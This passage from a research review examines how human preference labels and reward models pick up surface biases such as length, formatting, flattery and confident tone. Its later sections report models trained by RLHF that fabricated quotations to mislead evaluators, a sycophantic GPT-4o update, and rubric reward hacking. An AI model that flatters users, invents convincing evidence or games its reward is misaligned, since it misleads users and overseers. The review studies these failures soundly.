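Mikhailov, Artemova and colleagues (2025), in *Overview of the Preference Prediction Task at the ELOQUENT 2025 lab*, describe a competition that compared AI systems' explanations of human preferences with explanations people had written. They collected 1,242 comparisons with explanations from 15 experienced annotators. As scored by an AI judge, the winning system's explanations matched the human ones 33% of the time. That system used a very small model and often predicted the wrong choice, so current models would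 probably do better.

### What raters highlight

Highlighting should give more precise information than a written reason, because the rater has to point to particular words. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), four raters marked passages they liked or disliked in pairs of long responses, ticked boxes to explain each mark, and then chose the better response.

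Raters marked an average of 4.7 disliked passages and 0.5 liked ones per response. The published totals imply that highlights averaged about 80 words, so raters were generally marking whole sentences or paragraphs. This suggests that they didn't base their choices on one or two striking phrases, although a rater may have marked five passages and decided based on one.

All four raters annotated the same 100 items. They agreed moderately on which response was better (Fleiss' kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement) but hardly at all on the exact passages they highlighted. CH-Wang and colleagues point out that nobody had asked the raters to mark every strength and weakness, and that two people can make the same criticism with slightly different highlights. Even so, people can evidently agree on the better response while pointing to different text, much as PreferRead's raters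 lingered on different words.

The order of the tasks could also have affected the choices, as it affected overall scores in the study by Hosking and colleagues. A rater who has just marked five bad passages may choose differently from one who has only read the response.

### When stated reasons can be trusted

In *Telling More Than We Can Know*, Nisbett and Wilson (1977) reviewed experiments in which people did not realise what had influenced them. In the best-known one, people compared four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. No one mentioned position as a reason, and according to lecture notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, nearly everyone denied its influence when asked directly.

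Nisbett and Wilson argued that people asked to explain a judgement infer a plausible cause, as an outsider might, rather than observing the real one. If so, their reports should be correct when the real cause is plausible and they noticed it. The encyclopedia article *Introspection illusion* lists these conditions and adds that reports get worse with time. People also tend to overlook influences from the judging procedure, such as the order of the options.

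Critics have disputed the sceptical conclusion since the 1970s. Some objected that Nisbett and Wilson never defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report. A reanalysis of a related experiment found that participants did have some insight. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argued that the usual readings of the stockings experiment are mistaken about what introspection is supposed to reveal. A shopper may be right that the last pair felt softer without knowing that its position was the reason.

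Raters' reasons should therefore be most reliable for mistakes they noticed. If a rater writes that a response gives the wrong dose, and it does, the dose probably counted against it. Raters are likely to understate the influence of tone and screen position, because few people would consider these good grounds for a choice. The HelpSteer raters did mention length fairly often, but their guidelines explicitly covered it.

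### Choice blindness

In most studies of stated reasons, researchers don't know what caused the choice. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, avoided this problem by asking people to explain a choice they hadn't made. Participants picked the more attractive of two women's faces in photographs. In some trials, the researchers secretly switched the photographs before asking for a reason.

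Participants noticed only 13% of the switches at the time. In the other trials, they usually explained why they preferred the face they had rejected. According to the British Psychological Society, these explanations were as emotional, detailed and confident as the ones for real choices. The researchers called the effect choice blindness. *How something can be said about Telling More Than We Can Know* (Johansson, Hall and colleagues, 2006) connected it to Nisbett and Wilson's work.

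A later experiment found the same effect with jams and teas as with faces. People noticed at most a third of secret switches between two jams or two teas, and at most half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit.

In *Aligning to Illusions*, Wu (2026) tested preference labelling in the same way. Fifty people recruited through Prolific each compared 20 pairs of responses from HH-RLHF. After some choices, Wu showed participants one response on a new page, told them they had selected it, and asked them to justify their choice. For four of the 20 pairs, it was the response they had rejected.

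Participants pointed out 18 of the 200 swaps (9%), and 39 of the 50 pointed out none. One participant chose an answer that explained the name "morning star" by linking Lucifer to Venus. The next page showed the other answer, which called Lucifer a planet, and the participant praised that answer for being specific and accurate.

Participants probably noticed some of the 91% of swaps that nobody reported. Wu counted a swap as detected only if the participant explicitly said that the response wasn't the one they had chosen, so criticising the response did not count. About 40% of participants showed some awareness of the swaps, including nine who never objected but described them in a questionnaire at the end. Some may have assumed they had clicked the wrong button, or may not have wanted to challenge the people paying them. Some explanations also described the response the participant had originally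 chosen, even though a different one was on the screen.

Swaps may have been easy to miss because HH-RLHF responses are short and many pairs are close in quality. Participants matched the original labels only 56% of the time. They also had to rely on memory, because the page did not show the other response.

The experiment shows that raters can write a fluent, specific reason for choosing a response they rejected moments earlier. Wu found no difference in length or timing between these explanations and genuine ones, so developers would struggle to identify them. The experiment doesn't show that the labels were wrong, because participants had already chosen before the swap, and no ordinary labelling system would swap the responses.

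Similar caution applies to AI judges. Wu calmly told 15 models that they had chosen the response they had actually rejected. Nine of them almost always corrected this false claim when their earlier reasoning was still in the conversation. But when the first answer had contained only the choice, DeepSeek-R1 accepted the claim 52% of the time, up from 1.5% with its reasoning present. Several other models still corrected it almost every time.

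### Whether there was a settled preference to explain

A reason is also less informative if the rater would have chosen differently on another day. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), ten people repeated 75 comparisons after three days and preferred the same response 68% of the time. The figure was 74% when they had first called one response much better and 59% when they had called it slightly better. With so few comparisons, the 68% has a margin of error of about 11 points.

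If a rater has a usual favourite in every pair, a 68% match means the rater picks it about 80% of the time. Even a perfect account of the rater's usual reasons would then not explain about one choice in five. *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?* (2025) also found that qualified people often made inconsistent choices between complex, high-quality responses.

Ghafouri and colleagues distinguish several possible sources of inconsistency. A person has a non-attitude if they hold no view and answer only because the task requires it. They have a constructed preference if they form a view on the spot from whatever stands out, and a genuine preference if their view is reasonably stable. Some inconsistencies may also come from the measurement itself, for example when someone misreads the task.

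Their diagnostics test whether a preference is stable. Researchers can ask the same question again later, reword it without changing its meaning, reverse the order of the options, or compare answers to related questions. None of these checks would detect that two raters consistently use "helpful" to mean different things.

The researchers applied some of these checks to the scores in PRISM, which run from 1 to 100. They found 44 cases in which the same person gave an identical prompt and response scores at least 15 points apart. They classified 25 of these as non-attitudes and 14 as constructed preferences. One person gave the greeting "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

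The 25 non-attitudes make up 57% of the cases, but that doesn't estimate how common they are among ratings in general, because the researchers selected only inconsistent ratings. The categories also depend partly on the content. A large change in the score for a greeting counts as a non-attitude because a greeting gives people little to have a view about. The researchers infer what the rater was thinking and have no independent way to check.

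The finding that 18.6% of majority verdicts flip comes from PluriHarms, a data set in which people rate how harmful prompts are from 0 to 100. One person gave ratings of 100 and 0 to two requests for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems that differed only in wording. Across prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the paired ratings differed by more than 30 points. The more consistent half of raters gave harm ratings about 13 points higher on average, so removing the least consistent raters moved some prompts across the line between harmless and harmful.

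The new verdicts aren't necessarily better. Someone who rates almost everything near 100 will look very consistent, even if they don't think carefully about each prompt. Ghafouri and colleagues say it is still unknown whether filtering raters this way improves reward models.

The 18.6% figure shouldn't be applied to choices between responses. A rater who becomes stricter might lower response A from 70 to 55 and response B from 50 to 35. That would look like two inconsistencies on a scale, but the rater would still choose A. Judging how harmful a prompt is also depends more on values than deciding which recipe is easier to follow does. Researchers can still use the diagnostics on choices by repeating or rewording comparisons. The 68% result suggests they would find many unstable choices, especially where the rater had only a slight preference.

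### Answers with planted errors

Editing responses avoids the problem of self-report. Researchers change the text and compare the votes, so raters don't need to know what influenced them. *Style Over Substance* (Wu and Aji, 2023) was an early attempt that used GPT-4's answers to 40 general questions.

For each question, the researchers had GPT-4 write 12 versions of an answer, then edited them by hand where necessary. The versions were about 50 or 100 words long, and some contained factual, spelling or grammatical errors. Some of the major factual errors were absurd, such as an answer that recommended ten cups of coffee a day for stress, along with "Floga", a mixture of flute-playing and yoga.

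The researchers collected votes from 377 crowdworkers and 20 people with master's degrees, whom they called experts. They converted the votes into Elo scores:

| Version | Crowdworkers | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct, about 100 words | 1091 | 1162 |
| Correct, about 50 words | 970 | 1029 |
| One minor factual error | 1074 | 1137 |
| About three minor factual errors | 1032 | 1024 |
| About three major factual errors | 1025 | 892 |
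| Spelling errors | 1041 | 1138 |
| Grammatical errors | 1015 | 1108 |

In this table, all the versions with errors are about 100 words long. If ties count as half a win, the crowdworkers' scores imply that the full correct answer would beat the short correct answer 67% of the time, but the answer with major errors only 59% of the time. For experts, the figures are 68% and 83%.

Wu and Aji conclude that judges rate answers with factual errors more favourably than answers that are short or ungrammatical. The crowdworkers' scores fit this, although answers with major factual errors scored only 10 points higher than ungrammatical ones. The experts' scores don't fit, because answers with major factual errors scored well below both short and ungrammatical ones.

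The expert scores are imprecise because experts judged only 200 comparisons, about 33 for each version. This gives each score a standard error of roughly 60 points. Wu and Aji defend the sample size by noting that the US Chess Federation considers 25 games enough to assess a player.

The crowdworkers probably missed many errors rather than noticing them and not minding. When asked separately about accuracy, they scored short correct answers 963 and short answers with major errors 955. The study made them wait 20 seconds before voting, but at the reading speed in PreferRead, reading two 100-word answers in full would take more than a minute.

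The experiment is now mostly of historical interest. Current models seldom make mistakes as obvious as Floga. The study also did not isolate the effect of individual passages, because GPT-4 wrote each version separately and a correct answer could differ from a flawed one in nearly every sentence. Judges were also instructed to consider the level of detail, which gave them a legitimate reason to prefer longer answers.

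Other edits have similar limits as tests of individual passages. Hosking and colleagues changed the tone of whole responses, and Stiennon and colleagues compared their edited summaries only with the originals. CH-Wang and colleagues came closer to such a test by having a model rewrite one disliked passage at a time. But they used the 1,303 edits as training data without asking people whether each one had improved the response. They warn that some intermediate versions may be worse because the new passage no longer fits the rest.

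### Changing one span at a time

A direct test of the claim that a few spans drive preference labels would take ordinary pairs of responses and edit one span in one response from each pair, leaving the other response unchanged. Each rater would see only one version of a pair. The researchers would also need to edit randomly chosen spans, because editing only conspicuous ones would not show whether changes elsewhere matter less.

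Each span could appear in eight versions: correct or wrong, early or late, and plain or prominent (in bold type or on its own line, for example). All versions should be the same length. Researchers should also include some harmless rewording as a control, because any edit can make a sentence more awkward.

Varying both the quality of content and its prominence would help separate attention to content from a liking for bold type. If bolding a number helps a response as much when the number is wrong as when it is right, raters are responding to the formatting. If a wrong number hurts a response more when it is bold, the bold type is helping raters notice the error.

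Vote share is a better outcome than a simple count of flipped labels. If p and p_s are again the shares of raters who choose response A before and after the edit, and one randomly chosen rater judges each version, their labels differ with probability

p(1 − p_s) + p_s(1 − p)

When p is 0.8 and the edit has no effect, the labels still differ 32% of the time. When p is 0.5, they differ 50% of the time whatever the edit does. Flip counts are therefore useless for evenly divided pairs, where a small change in the text could have the greatest effect.

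For an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two vote shares at the usual 5% significance level, the number of labels needed for each version is about

n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

Detecting a change from 50% to 55% takes about 1,560 labels per version, or 3,100 in total. The same total is enough to detect an average effect of quality across all eight versions, with about 390 labels for each. Testing whether that effect depends on position or prominence takes far more:

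| Five-point difference to detect | Total labels |
|---|---|
| Correct span compared with wrong span | about 3,100 |
| Cost of an error early compared with late | about 12,600 |
| Effect of prominence on that early–late difference | about 50,000 |

These totals assume independent labels and vote shares near 50%. Researchers could spread the labels over hundreds of pairs to estimate average effects, but the averages wouldn't show which span determined raters' preference in any particular pair.

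The few-spans claim predicts large effects for a few passages, and large effects take far fewer labels to detect than small ones. If a response has ten spans and altering one of them moves the vote from 60% to 40%, detecting that change would take about 160 labels per version, allowing for ten separate tests. Covering the original and all ten edits would take fewer than 1,800 labels. Showing that the other spans barely matter is harder, because narrowing the margin of error for one effect to five points takes about 770 labels per version.

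Researchers could also ask these raters for their reasons, to measure how much self-reports leave out. In the egg example, suppose that deleting the bold tip lowers response A's vote share by 15 percentage points, but only 4% of the raters who saw the tip mention it. Then at least 11% of raters chose A because of the tip but gave some other reason.

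## What a reward model learns from such labels

A reward model's training data contain only the two responses and a record of which one the rater preferred, so even if an experiment showed that one bold sentence had decided a label, the model would still have to infer that sentence's influence from these data.

### One label for every token

Training adjusts the reward model to reduce a number called the loss. For a single pair of responses it is

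L = −log P

P is the Bradley-Terry probability that the model assigns to the rater's choice. If the chosen response scores 1.3 and the rejected one 0.5, P is 0.69 and the loss is 0.37. If the rater had chosen the other response, P would be 0.31 and the loss 1.17. Each training step raises the chosen response's score and lowers the rejected one's in proportion to 1 − P, so pairs whose labels the model already predicts confidently hardly change the model.

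This formula uses one score for each whole response and has no terms for individual words or sentences. The model usually computes that score from its internal state at the last token, which depends on all the tokens before it, so the gradient passes back through the network to all of them.

A simplified reward model shows what follows. Suppose the score is a weighted sum of features, r = w₁x₁ + … + wₙxₙ, where each x counts how often a feature appears in the response. After one pair, each weight changes by

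Δw = η × (1 − P) × (x in chosen − x in rejected)

where η is the size of the training step. In the egg example, response A had a greeting, a storage time of one week and a bold tip, B had a storage time of three weeks, and the rater chose A only because of the tip. If all weights start at zero, P is 0.5. With η = 0.1, the weights for the greeting, "one week" and the bold tip all rise by 0.05, and the weight for "three weeks" falls by 0.05. The sentence about shells gets nothing because it is in both responses. The tip decided the label, but it gets no more credit than the greeting.

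More pairs can correct this. If greetings also appear in many losing responses, their weight moves back towards zero. But more pairs help only if some responses have one feature without the other. If every thorough answer has bold headings and no other answer does, a model that rewards thoroughness and a model that rewards bold headings fit the labels equally well. Their scores differ later, when a chatbot in training writes a thin answer with bold headings.

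Real reward models form their own features instead of counting items on a list, but they face the same ambiguity.

### Why surface features are easy to learn

Suppose a data set has 10,000 pairs. In 4,500 of them, one response has more formatting, and raters prefer it 60% of the time. Only two pairs concern how long boiled eggs keep, and raters prefer the correct answer in both. If all scores start equal, each win raises a feature's weight by half a unit and each loss lowers it by the same amount. Formatting gets a net increase of 0.5 × (2,700 − 1,800) = 450 units, compared with 1 unit for the fact about eggs.

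This exaggerates the problem, because a reward model starts as a language model already trained on a lot of text. If it can recognise many kinds of error, then wrong storage times, wrong doses and wrong dates may all activate one shared feature, something like "contains a mistake", which could be common enough to learn. This still depends on raters noticing the errors. If they catch 30% of them and otherwise choose at random, the correct response wins only 65% of the time, not much more often than the formatted one in this example.

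In *A Long Way to Go*, Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) found a stark case of this with response length. They trained a reward model on each of three data sets, then used each reward model to train a chatbot based on Meta's early Llama 7B model. WebGPT has human labels for answers to general questions, Stack Exchange has upvotes on technical answers, and RLCD has synthetic labels for responses from a model that was told to write good and bad ones.

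| Data set | Longer response preferred in the labels | Correlation of score with length | Share of reward gain left at equal length |
|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 0.72 | 2% |
| Stack Exchange | 59.6% | 0.55 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 0.67 | 27% |

The last column shows how much training raised the chatbot's reward when responses are compared only with others of similar length. For WebGPT, almost none of the gain remained, because the chatbot had raised its reward mainly by writing 230 tokens instead of 100.

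The researchers then discarded the reward model and rewarded the chatbot only for approaching a target length. Its responses beat those of the untrained version 56% of the time on WebGPT and 64% on RLCD, compared with 58% and 63% after normal training with the reward model. AI judges made these comparisons, and such judges tend to rate longer responses higher. This bias doesn't fully explain the results, though, because picking the longest of eight responses from the untrained version won only 48% and 52% of the time.

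Singhal and colleagues also tracked individual pairs during training and found that the model's confidence stayed near zero for most of them. In most of the few pairs where its confidence rose, the longer response was the preferred one, and most of its confident mistakes came from choosing the longer response. Balancing the data so that long and short responses won equally often removed the correlation between length and reward for two data sets, but left it at 0.62 for RLCD.

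A reward model's scores can have a 0.72 correlation with length without overestimating raters' preference for longer responses, even if that preference shows up in only 55.7% of pairs. A model that had learned only this preference would score the longer response 0.23 higher, which correctly predicts that it wins 55.7% of the time, and its scores would correlate almost perfectly with length. But using those scores to choose between responses would turn a slight preference into an extreme one, because the longest response would win every time.

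### Taste, shortcuts and exaggeration

A reward model's bias towards a surface feature may come from any of three sources. Raters may like the feature itself, as someone following a recipe may like numbered steps. They may use it as a proxy for quality, for example by trusting a confident tone because they have no time to check the claims. Or they may not care about it, and the model has learned and exaggerated a correlation between the feature and their labels.

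In principle, one could tell these apart by changing only that feature and showing both versions to three judges:

| Source of the bias | Raters with time to check | Ordinary raters | Reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real taste | Prefer it | Prefer it | Prefers it |
| Shortcut | Don't prefer it | Prefer it | Prefers it |
| Exaggeration | Don't prefer it | Don't prefer it | Prefers it |

The comparison in the last two columns comes from *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues, 2025). GPT-4o rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, heavier in jargon, more flattering or vaguer. It then rewrote each of these again without the added feature, so that both versions in a pair were GPT-4o rewrites. For each feature, three people judged each of 100 pairs, and the researchers used the majority judgment. Four reward models trained on the Skywork collection scored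 the same pairs.

The models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4% of pairs. Some disagreement is unavoidable because a majority of three raters is noisy. If raters agreed with each other 73% of the time, as in several earlier data sets, even a model that perfectly matched the wider population's preferences would disagree with three-person majorities on between 7% and 27% of pairs, which is still below the observed 39.4%.

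Results differed widely across the five features. The reward models chose the list-like version 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. This human preference looks like taste, or possibly a shortcut, and the models reproduced it closely. Exaggeration is most plausible for jargon and vagueness, which the models favored much more than people did. For both features, the models disagreed with the human majority on more than half of the pairs.

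People chose the flattering version about half the time and the reward models slightly less often. Despite these similar rates, the models' choices conflicted with people's on about 41% of pairs. When Bharadwaj and colleagues used general-purpose chatbots as judges, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the chatbots chose the flattering version 75% to 85% of the time.

The researchers looked for the origin of these biases in 2,500 of the training pairs. When only one response was list-like, it won 65.5% of the time, and when only one used jargon, it won 54.4% of the time. They describe these as human choices, but other models produced most of Skywork's labels, so some of the exaggeration may have occurred when a previous reward model labelled the data. The jargon figure may also reflect substance, since an expert answer tends to contain both more technical terms and more information. People's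 preference for jargon was weaker on the edited pairs, where the information stayed roughly the same.

### The highest- and lowest-scoring words

If credit spreads over everything in a response, individual words should receive some of it. In *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*, Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) looked for this by having ten reward models score every token in their vocabularies as the complete answer to "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The vocabularies contained about 128,000 tokens for models based on Llama 3 and 256,000 for those based on Gemma.

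Two reward models from the same developer produced quite different rankings. One ranked "LOVE" first and the obscure coinage "sonder" near the top, with slurs and words for violence at the bottom. The other ranked "freedom" first, and most of its lowest scores went to fragments of computer code.

Both also gave very low scores to some ordinary words for minority groups, such as "homosexuals". Christian and colleagues suggest that these words appear disproportionately in unsafe or rejected training responses. If people reject hateful responses, and hateful responses mention certain groups more often than other responses do, the names of those groups get lower scores along with the insults, even if no rater objected to the names themselves. The researchers didn't trace the scores back to particular training pairs, so this explanation is a plausible guess.

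Common words also tended to score higher than rare ones. After the researchers controlled for how positive each word was, this tendency was statistically significant in two of the ten models when the question was about the best thing ever, in five when it was about the greatest, and in eight when it was about the worst. They suspect the tendency comes from the underlying language model, which has learned to assign common words higher probability. If so, a reward model can have surface biases that didn't come from the labels.

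One-word answers are unlike nearly all of these models' training data, so a low score for a word on its own doesn't show how much that word would lower the score of a three-paragraph response. However, the researchers found similar patterns when they searched for high- and low-scoring sequences of several tokens.

### Picking the best of 16

Even an accurate reward model with a modest surface bias can cause trouble, because developers use it to select responses. In best-of-N selection, a chatbot writes N responses and the developer keeps the one the reward model scores highest.

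Suppose the score is

r = 0.8q + 0.6s

where q is substance and s is surface appeal. Across the chatbot's responses, both are independent and normally distributed with mean 0 and variance 1. Because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1, r has variance 1 too. A response with score r has an expected substance of 0.8r and an expected surface appeal of 0.6r. The highest of 16 such scores averages about 1.77, so the winning response has, on average,

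q = 0.8 × 1.77 = 1.41

s = 0.6 × 1.77 = 1.06

The reward model gives more weight to substance, but selecting responses by its score adds three units of surface appeal for every four of substance. If surface appeal is harmless, selection improves responses. If each unit of surface appeal lowers a response's value to the user by c units, selection changes the overall value by (0.8 − 0.6c) × 1.77. At c = 1, the gain is 0.35. At c = 1.33 the gain is zero, and above that selection makes responses worse. Generating more candidates changes the size of the effect but not its direction.

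A penalty that grows is more realistic. A few headings do little harm, but a response made entirely of headings is hard to read, and one with none may be too. Let the value to the user be q − s²/2. The last column shows how much better the selected response is than one picked at random.

| Candidates | Substance | Surface appeal | Gain in value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.82 | 0.62 | 0.72 |
| 16 | 1.41 | 1.06 | 0.98 |
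| 50 | 1.80 | 1.35 | 1.03 |
| 200 | 2.20 | 1.65 | 0.99 |
| 1,000 | 2.59 | 1.94 | 0.86 |

Selection stops helping at around 50 candidates. Substance keeps improving after that, but the harm from surface appeal grows faster. The reward rises steadily throughout the table, so someone tracking only the reward would miss this.

Reinforcement learning has a similar effect. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) analyses the ideal case, in which training multiplies each response's probability by e^(βr) and then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. A larger β means harder training. In the example above, this raises the average score by exactly β, so substance rises by 0.8β and surface appeal by 0.6β.

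Their more general result is that optimisation makes a behaviour more common if it is overrepresented among high-scoring responses. They tested this with questions in which the user suggests a wrong answer. For each question, a model wrote 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, and public reward models scored them. Agreeing responses scored higher on average on roughly 30% to 40% of the questions. Best-of-N selection then made a chatbot agree with users more often on those questions and less often on the others.

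Shapira and colleagues also show that most raters can prefer agreement without producing a reward biased toward it. Suppose raters compare one agreeing response with each of ten corrections. They prefer the agreeing response to nine of the corrections 60% of the time, but they prefer the tenth correction to it 99% of the time. The agreeing response then wins 54% of all votes. But Bradley-Terry scores depend on log-odds, where the one strong preference outweighs the nine weak ones. The agreeing response's log-odds average 0.9 × 0.41 − 0.1 × 4.60 = −0.09, so the corrections score slightly higher on average.

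### Training that made wrong answers convincing

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how such training affects the people judging the results in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. In one task, a model based on Llama 2 7B chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. In the other, a coding model wrote a short program. Evaluators had three minutes to judge an answer, with access to the passage, or ten minutes to judge a program, which they could run on their own tests. The 35 people who judged answers were experienced readers, and the 10 who judged programs were students who knew Python. Both groups were paid more for judging correctly.

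There was very little time to read the passages, which averaged about 5,000 tokens. At four words a second, a person reads about 700 words in three minutes, less than a fifth of a passage that long.

The table shows how often evaluators accepted a wrong answer, on questions that the model got wrong both before and after training.

| Task and source of the reward | Before training | After training |
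|---|---|---|
| Passages, reward model trained on Arena votes | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Passages, reward model trained on judgements of correctness | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programs, reward for passing the two easiest tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The share of answers that were actually correct hardly changed. Only the top row involves ordinary preference labels.

After training, the models' arguments were more consistent, and their invented evidence was more believable. In one answer about open-access publishing, the trained model made up quotations full of economic statistics, and the evaluator cited the statistics as a reason for agreeing. These conspicuous quotations seem to have decided the judgement, although nobody tested the answer without them. The models' programs became harder to read but often passed all the tests that evaluators thought to write.

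Chandna, Fluri and Carroll examined the code in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* and found that the training program cut each passage off so early that 86% to 88% of the questions became unanswerable, by GPT-4o's assessment. The reward models received none of the passage. When the team reran the experiment, the trained model gave the same letter, A or B, about 98% of the time, whatever the question.

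The critics then fixed these problems for the Arena-style reward model, used the newer Llama 3.1, and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they put the cuts back but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose.

Wen's team told them that the limited information was deliberate, to imitate evaluators who can't check everything. This argument has some merit, because a reward model that can't see the passage is much like one trained by raters who never checked a fact, so it can only reward what sounds right. Wen and colleagues also found that a model trained on true correctness misled evaluators far less often. But they presented their set-up as standard practice, and developers would normally give both models the text they need. The experiment is good evidence of what happens when the reward contains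 almost no information about substance. Its percentages are a poor guide to ordinary training, and the corrected run suggests that a general reward model can train a chatbot to answer correctly. Chandna and colleagues did not repeat the human evaluations, so nobody knows whether the corrected model would still have misled people.

### The GPT-4o update

The clearest example from a widely used product is the version of GPT-4o that OpenAI released in April 2025 after adding users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to its training. According to OpenAI, the model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback.

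Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour was slightly off. But the standard evaluations, none of which measured flattery, looked good, and the small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it. OpenAI released the update because of those results and later called that the wrong decision.

The trial with users was a poor check for flattery because it relied partly on thumbs-up ratings and side-by-side preferences, the same kind of reaction used in training. If people reward flattery in the moment, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

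Flattery can have a small effect on any single choice, as it did in the HUMAINE votes, and still matter after heavy optimisation. But OpenAI's account doesn't establish how much the ratings contributed. The update combined several changes, including some to the chatbot's memory of past conversations, and the company gave only an early assessment of their effects. Users' ratings of their own conversations also differ from labels by paid raters, who seldom have a personal stake in the answer.

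### Reward models in 2026

Length bias has shrunk a good deal since 2023. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five public reward models, four of them close to the state of the art, in *One Bias After Another*. Across 64 chatbot responses to the same prompt, the correlation between score and length averaged about 0.10 in absolute value, compared with 0.55 to 0.72 in the study by Singhal and colleagues.

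Some developers have overcorrected for length bias. Fein and colleagues had a model pad correct solutions to school maths problems from an average of 171 words to 477. The oldest reward model picked the correct solution over a wrong one more often when the correct one was padded, but several of the newer ones did so less often. A reward model can reasonably mark down padding, but not so much that it prefers a wrong solution to a correct one.

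All five reward models penalized hedging. When the researchers put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of correct answers, the models' accuracy fell by an average of 22.6%. The models also scored wrong answers higher without a hedge than with one. Training a chatbot on such scores would reward it for sounding certain, which may be how training raised assertiveness in the models that Hosking and colleagues compared.

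Reward models also still favour agreement with the user. Fein and colleagues took questions that a reward model could answer correctly and added a wrong suggestion from the user. The models then favoured the wrong answer 24% to 63% of the time. The oldest model did worst, but one of the newer ones reached 58%. Shapira and colleagues found 30% to 40% by a different method. Together, the studies are fairly strong evidence that the bias has persisted through several generations of reward models. Neither study traced the bias to particular labels or could test the private reward models behind the leading chatbots.

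Chatbots' prose also still has a recognisable style. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (Anand, Singh and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of models, one from before and one from after the later stages of training. Both models continued the openings of human-written essays, stories and articles at about the same length. Pangram, an AI-writing detector, flagged 9.2% of the earlier versions' continuations and 98.5% of the later versions'. The later stages include imitating example answers as well as learning from preferences, so the study doesn't show how much of the style is due to raters.

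## Changes to rating and training that could help

Developers can change how raters read responses, how their judgements become labels, or how a reward model learns from those labels. Changes at a later step can't recover information lost at an earlier one. If no rater notices a wrong dose in the last paragraph of a response, the labels contain no information about the error, so changing the training can't teach the reward model to penalise it.

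### Getting raters to the end of a response

Developers can address skipping most directly by asking raters a question that only someone who read the last third of the response could answer, and discarding the label if the answer is wrong. Stiennon and colleagues made raters write down what each summary meant, and Chang and colleagues removed workers who summarised their conversations badly. Neither study shows how much its check changed the labels, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

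Discarding labels from raters who fail a multiple-choice question about the end of a response could have a large effect. Suppose 60% of raters read to the end and 95% of them answer correctly, while the other 40% guess among four options. After one question, 0.57/(0.57 + 0.10) = 85% of the remaining labels come from people who read everything. After two questions, about 96% do.

Asking raters a question about the response before they vote can also distort their choice. A rater who has just searched the last paragraph for an answer will probably give that paragraph more weight than an ordinary reader would. Asking about a randomly chosen passage after the vote avoids most of this problem, although raters who expect a question will still read differently.

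### Judging claim by claim

Another way to make people read everything is to have them judge one claim at a time. Krishna, Bransom and colleagues (2023), in *LongEval*, tested this on 120 summaries of science fiction stories and biomedical articles, averaging a little over 200 words. The question was whether the source document supported what the summary said. With one method, three raters each scored the whole summary. With the other, three raters marked every clause as supported or unsupported, and the score was

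F = supported clauses / all clauses

The table shows the standard deviation between raters' scores on a 100-point scale.

| Summaries | Whole summary | Clause by clause |
|---|---|---|
| Stories | 18.5 | 6.8 |
| Biomedical articles | 11.8 | 7.3 |
| Biomedical articles, less copying from the source | 11.7 | 9.3 |

Both methods ranked the summarising systems in the same order, but clause-by-clause scores varied much less from rater to rater. Some of this difference comes from averaging over many clauses. If raters marked clauses at random, with an 80% chance of marking each one as supported, their scores for a 25-clause summary would have a standard deviation of only √(0.8 × 0.2 / 25), or 8 points. For the stories, the two methods also used different raters, which may explain some of the difference. The raters clearly weren't guessing, though, because in a separate test with planted errors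 they judged 93% of clauses correctly, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.71.

The method is slow. Raters in that test took a median of 41 seconds per clause, so 25 clauses would take about 17 minutes, though this includes time spent consulting a source of about 5,000 words. Krishna and colleagues found that judging a random half of the clauses gave nearly the same ranking of summaries (a Kendall's tau of 0.78 to 0.89, where 1 is an identical order) but increased the spread between raters by 30% to 40%. Sampling is riskier when a response has a single serious error. One rater who checks a random half of the clauses will miss it half the time, and three raters who each check an independently chosen random half will all miss it one time in eight.

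The formula also gives a trivial clause the same weight as one that states a dose. But developers don't have to average the separate judgements. They can instead reject a response for one bad sentence, a strict rule that raters in the study by Zhang and colleagues often didn't apply. Claim-by-claim rating still can't replace a preference label, because a response that makes one true but useless claim scores 100%.

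### Rubrics, fact-checking aids and experts

A written rubric lists the qualities raters should judge. Asking raters separate questions raised agreement in *Safe RLHF*. In the study by Hosking and colleagues, overall scores tracked specific errors more closely when people had looked for those errors first. *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training* (Wu, Hu and colleagues, 2023) reported higher agreement on concrete error types than on overall preferences. But a rater can still give every criterion the same score, so a rubric doesn't prevent a halo effect, and qualities the rubric leaves out stop counting toward the rating.

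An AI judge can apply a rubric to far more responses than people can, but it has its own biases, such as GPT-4 Turbo's strong preference for long and formatted answers. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) deliberately added biases to an AI judge's scores and compared the result with a "clean" judge. To validate the clean judge, two of the researchers used the same rubric to score responses from 24 points in training. Their scores differed from the judge's by 0.095 on average, on a scale from 0 to 1.

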